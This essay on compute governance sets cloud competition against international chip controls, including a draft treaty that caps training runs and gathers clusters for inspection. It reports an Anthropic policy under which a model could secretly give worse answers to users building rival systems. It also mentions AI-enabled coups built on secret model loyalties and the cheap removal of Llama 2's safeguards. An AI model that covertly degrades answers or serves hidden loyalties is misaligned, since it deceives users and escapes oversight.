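At an FTC event in January 2024, the chip entrepreneur Daven Rauchwerk said that if he had a magic wand, the United States would have 10,000 cloud companies. Cath (2024), an anthropologist who studies the cloud industry, objects in *Is “More Clouds” the Future We Want?* that such a market would not necessarily do less harm. She compares it to oil, where thousands of small producers with the same business model would pollute as much as one giant. She does not defend the present monopolies, but she also doubts that easier switching would change much, because many people in the industry told her that each cloud has its own speciality.

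Her objection applies to safety as well. Every cloud earns more when customers use more compute, whether or not it has a parent that builds models, so 10,000 clouds without reporting duties would have little reason to ask customers how they use it. To address this kind of problem, Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes combining separation with a dedicated regulator that would audit and stress-test the clouds.

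Defenders of large integrated companies cite the benefits of scale, security and investment. Scale is a strong argument against splitting a cloud in half, because bigger data centres are cheaper to run and one security team can protect many customers. It is a weaker argument against separating cloud providers from AI developers, because AWS would remain as large as before.

On security, Aguirre suggests that integrated companies may be better placed to meet strict cybersecurity standards. If DeepMind rented from an independent cloud, its models would be stored on another company's machines, where more people might have access to them. The Cipher Brief's *Tech Antitrust Bill Could Expose the Cloud to Foreign Threats* warns that a bill on platform access would force American companies to open their systems to unvetted outsiders, including companies linked to foreign intelligence services. This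 objection applies to equal access rather than to separation, and customer identification would partly address it. Size does not guarantee good security, either. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used staff based in China to support a cloud product that the US Defense Department and other agencies relied on.

The argument from investment is harder to judge. AWS brings in about two thirds of Amazon's profits, and without that money Amazon would have far less to spend on AI models and on stakes in companies like Anthropic. Ramzanali replies that shareholders could gain from a break-up, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts and some customers avoid a cloud that competes with them. But a higher share price would not necessarily pay for as many chips as AWS's profits do now. An independent AWS would keep its profits and could go on building data centres, while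 the developers would have to find other investors. If they failed, there would be fewer very large training runs. Aguirre notes that slowing AI development to deal with its risks might conflict with antitrust policy, which aims to strengthen competition.

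## Proposals to gather AI chips under international control, and the objection about power

Customer checks, reporting laws and chip registries do not stop companies from training ever larger models. Two proposals from late 2025 would do so by putting the world's AI chips under international supervision. These proposals take the idea of governing AI through a few chokepoints close to its limit, so the old objection that people able to halt AI could abuse that power applies to them most strongly.

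### A pause button in the supply chain

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a Compute Pause Button that would let governments halt any training run above an agreed size. An international agreement would set quotas for AI chip production and require a global chip registry and customer checks by cloud companies.

The most direct controls would be off-switches in the chips. Each digital licence would allow a chip a set number of operations, after which the chip would shut down or slow sharply. A new licence could arrive on a physical device, so the scheme would work even in a data centre with no internet connection. The authority in charge could pause AI development by no longer issuing licences. Chipmakers could probably add a basic version to existing chips within a year through a firmware update, but a well-funded owner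 might be able to defeat it.

A budget for each chip does not limit the size of a training run, because a developer can spread the work over more chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore consider also limiting how many chips can communicate at high speed. They admit that this is becoming less useful, since Google DeepMind has shown that training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need. The authority would have to add up what all the chips were doing, so the plan depends on a few known manufacturers and a complete list of owners. The chips could stay in many different places.

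Production quotas for AI chips would create a problem for competition policy. Al Ramiah and colleagues model the quotas on American limits for controlled drugs and on the oil cartel OPEC. A cap on new chips would make existing ones more valuable, so the five companies that own most of them would gain, while newcomers would struggle to buy chips. If chipmakers agreed on such a cap among themselves, competition authorities would normally prosecute them, so governments would have to impose it by law.

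### Every cluster above sixteen chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, would plausibly lead to human extinction if companies built it before learning to control it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

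| Size of training run (operations) | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run in advance and can monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban starts at a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. Developers could still run the models they already had, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

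To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a site it had declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would list the chips, update the list every 90 days, and need permission before moving any. Inspectors would have continuous access to the sites. Scher and colleagues would prefer chips whose computations can be verified remotely, which would make gathering them unnecessary, but they expect such chips to take another two to five years to develop.

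Until then, the draft relies on the number of sites staying small. Under its terms, countries must not spread their chips over more sites than inspectors can cover, and the coalition can order them to use fewer sites. If the world had 12 million H100-equivalents, they would fill 120 sites of 100,000 each or 12,000 sites of 1,000 each.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, 100 chips would take about four months and 1,000 would take 12 days. Yet they think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find, and they are unsure about clusters of 1,000. Satellites and electricity records might therefore miss some clusters that could break the ban. Governments would have to look for those through sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers.

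Better algorithms would make the hidden clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes sixteen chips two years now would take them less than three months if they started two years from now. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well as chips.

Under the proposal, large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, but nothing would be nationalised. Twenty cloud companies could in principle compete from the same few sites, but they would be less independent than they looked, because whoever ran the building would control their electricity and network connections.

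Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government currently has the political will for this. MIRI argues elsewhere that the agreement would not need every country to join, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to the cloud.

### Who would hold the power

Some of the clearest warnings about compute governance come from people who favour it. Sastry and colleagues write that governments could use it to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Hackers could also attack a remote off-switch, and a central record of who computes what would be worth stealing. Ansari also warns that compute governance could suppress academic and open-source research.

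Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting access to AI models could itself cause a catastrophe. He notes that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made so that people can only use it for good. A government that wants to prevent misuse must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The few people with full access can then do far more than everyone else, including the officials meant to regulate them. If AI becomes extremely powerful, ambitious people will try to join those few or steal the model. A board that licensed developers might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard would instead regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

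Howard's argument about unequal access has held up better than his claim that nobody can enforce limits on compute. He expected volunteers to train large models by linking gaming computers over the internet. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that training on so many scattered machines was not yet technically feasible, though DeepMind has since made it less far-fetched by reducing the bandwidth needed. Howard also thought any large company could afford to train a leading model, because doing so cost only about $100 million. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

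In his 2026 essay, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the risks of AI seriously but objects that a handful of companies have begun to decide, in the name of safety, who may do frontier research. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could secretly give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski argues that the company should never have assumed the decision was its own to make. He wants a publicly supported research commons with frontier-scale compute, though he admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

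Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider the most extreme case, in which AI helps someone seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI that does the work of soldiers and officials could remove this obstacle. A leader might staff the government or army with AI systems loyal only to him, or someone at a developer might build a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions use. A small group might also have sole access to AI very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

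Halting AI development would prevent anyone from training a more powerful model for such a coup, but it would leave existing advantages in place. Under the draft agreement, a company with an unreleased model could keep running it, while everyone else would be forbidden to train one as capable. The halt would preserve this inequality, possibly for decades, and those with the advantage would have a reason to prolong the halt.

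### Which of these dangers more clouds would reduce

Cloud competition would be most effective against companies that use compute for market or political power. If twenty independent providers rented out chips, none could exclude a rival developer by refusing to serve it, or threaten a government with the loss of most of the country's computing power. Competition would do less to lower the cost of entry. If it cut a $1 billion compute bill by a fifth, a newcomer would still need $800 million. Competition would not have stopped Anthropic's policy either, because Anthropic applied it to its own product, so users needed another developer to turn to rather than another cloud.

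Companies might also capture their regulator, though the effect of concentration on this risk is less certain. Five companies can agree on a lobbying position more easily than fifty, and a regulator dealing with fifty is more likely to find one that will contradict the others. But an industry does not have to be concentrated to win favours from government. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent for chip quotas, the American government rewarded farmers for producing less when the country had millions of farms. Quotas invite this kind of lobbying because each one is worth money to its holder. Fifty small cloud companies with their own chips might defend a limit on new ones as hard as five large companies would.

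Governments could themselves use the chokepoint to spy on people or pressure them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists surveillance of legitimate research, suppression of commercial competitors and politically motivated refusals of compute as possible abuses of controls built into chips. Competition among cloud providers would offer little protection, because a law binds all of them, however many there are. Competition helps a little against informal pressure. An official who wants customer records without a warrant has to persuade more companies, and one of them may refuse or tell a newspaper, although small providers have fewer lawyers to help them resist.

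A government may not need cloud providers to cut off access to AI models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everybody. Because the order went to the developer, customers would have lost the models no matter how many companies rented out the chips.

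### How far the safeguards stretch

Sastry and colleagues reply to the objection by proposing safeguards, beginning with narrow thresholds. Data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule that covers only very large clusters of them affects almost nobody. This works well for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which only large companies can afford to reach. The draft agreement provides much less of that protection, because three standard servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would exceed its limit, and a university department might own that many.

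A narrow rule can also target the wrong thing. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that officials favour compute because it suits export controls they already know how to enforce, and because it lets them count chips instead of deciding the disputed question of which uses of AI amount to a weapon.

Another safeguard is a privacy-preserving check, in which a chip confirms that a job followed the rules and reveals nothing else. Nuclear inspectors use a similar method to confirm facts about a warhead without seeing its design. For now, the draft agreement would instead require a developer planning a run of more than 10²² operations to show the coalition's staff all its training code and data. The staff could not take copies away, and the developer's systems would log what they looked at.

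Governments could also divide control among several bodies. Sastry and colleagues discuss a design in which a very large run could start only after several parties had signed for it electronically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They point out that this can spread power, but can also concentrate it, because each party with a veto can block runs it merely dislikes.

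Under the draft agreement, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each medium-sized run in writing, wherever it took place, so either country's inspectors could hold up a start-up in the other. Other countries would have no vote on the council unless the two founders admitted them. Ansari describes the likely resentment in countries with few advanced chips, some of which have too little compute to influence AI through it at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends open technical standards, so that no single company or country owns the means of checking chips.

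Time limits would stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year. In the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The halt as a whole is much harder to end because the council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place as long as both stayed in the agreement.

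Public accountability is the hardest safeguard to reproduce in an international body. Sastry and colleagues suggest court review, public reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent inspectors within the regulator. Citizens in a democracy can use these to hold their own government to account, but an international body led by the United States and China would answer mainly to those two governments. A company that lost access to its chips would need a way to appeal.

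Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse their system. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and obeys its owners. But they want a halt mainly because they think it probably would not obey anyone, in which case the danger is extinction rather than dictatorship. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near has less reason to accept such a strong international authority as the lesser evil.

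### Many owners and one inspector

Nuclear safeguards show that central oversight does not require central ownership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, which belong to many governments and companies. It uses inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If the world's AI chips were equivalent to 12 million H100s, 700 sites would have to hold an average of about 17,000 each. That is small for a modern AI data centre, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find sites of that size.

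The cost of inspection would be manageable. If each site needed ten resident inspectors at $200,000 a year each, inspecting 700 sites would cost $1.4 billion a year. Renting out 12 million H100s at $2 an hour would bring in about $210 billion a year, so a levy of less than 1% on that revenue would pay for the inspectors. The number of sites to inspect would be the same whether five companies owned them or two hundred did. American bank supervisors likewise oversee thousands of separately owned banks, though their record on money laundering is mixed.

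Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because private companies make many of the ingredients for ordinary purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers 193 countries, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. Inspectors have confirmed that virtually all the stockpiles governments declared were destroyed. They have also had to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, which had joined the convention.

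The nuclear record contains similar failures. Inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s, but it still built nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main treaty. All four failures were decisions by governments, and a more concentrated nuclear industry would not have prevented them. Scher and colleagues would consider even a record this good inadequate for AI, because they believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

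AI chips are also harder to inspect than uranium. An inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and infer what the material is for. An H100 looks the same whether it is folding proteins or training a forbidden model, so the inspector has to check what the chips are computing as well as count them. These checks would be slower if the chips had many owners with different software and security rules.

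A coalition could therefore accept a competitive cloud market if most chips stayed in large data centres. It would have more trouble if every new provider built its own small one. Remedies that help customers switch providers have little effect on the size of data centres, and cheap electricity and fast networking already favour large ones.

### Chips can be recalled, but models cannot

Defenders of concentration also reply that governments can loosen control later but cannot take back a capability once it has spread. The evidence for this is strongest for trained models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, and the draft agreement does not try to stop people from using those. Safety training offers little protection after release. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment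 in which researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip, after which the model answered most harmful requests.

Anthropic's suspension supports the same conclusion. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the company said that rival systems already had the weakness that had worried the government. If so, disabling one company's models achieves little. Scher and colleagues would conclude that governments have to act before anyone trains such a model, while Howard would take this as further proof that controlling access does not work.

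Howard also replies to the point about published models, arguing that a model that spreads reaches far more researchers and defenders than criminals, and that open-source software has shown that many people can help find and repair faults. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against biological weapons, where attack may be much cheaper than defence. Even in computer security, where defenders may win in the end, they expect a dangerous period before everyone has repaired their systems. The Llama experiment does not settle the matter, because it showed that the model would answer harmful questions but did not show that anybody came to harm as a result.

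Concentrated power can also be hard to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. One explanation, from Davidson and colleagues, is that a government that no longer needs soldiers or officials to cooperate has less to fear if they refuse.

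Cloud competition, however, spreads chips rather than models. Chips stay in buildings and become outdated within a few years. A government that allowed fifty companies to own large clusters could later require all fifty to declare them and admit inspectors, which it could not do with a published model. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days to gather the chips, but concede it could take longer if countries had to build more data centres first. They also warn that tracking gets harder as chips spread around the world, and that chips in countries that refused to join would be the hardest to recover.
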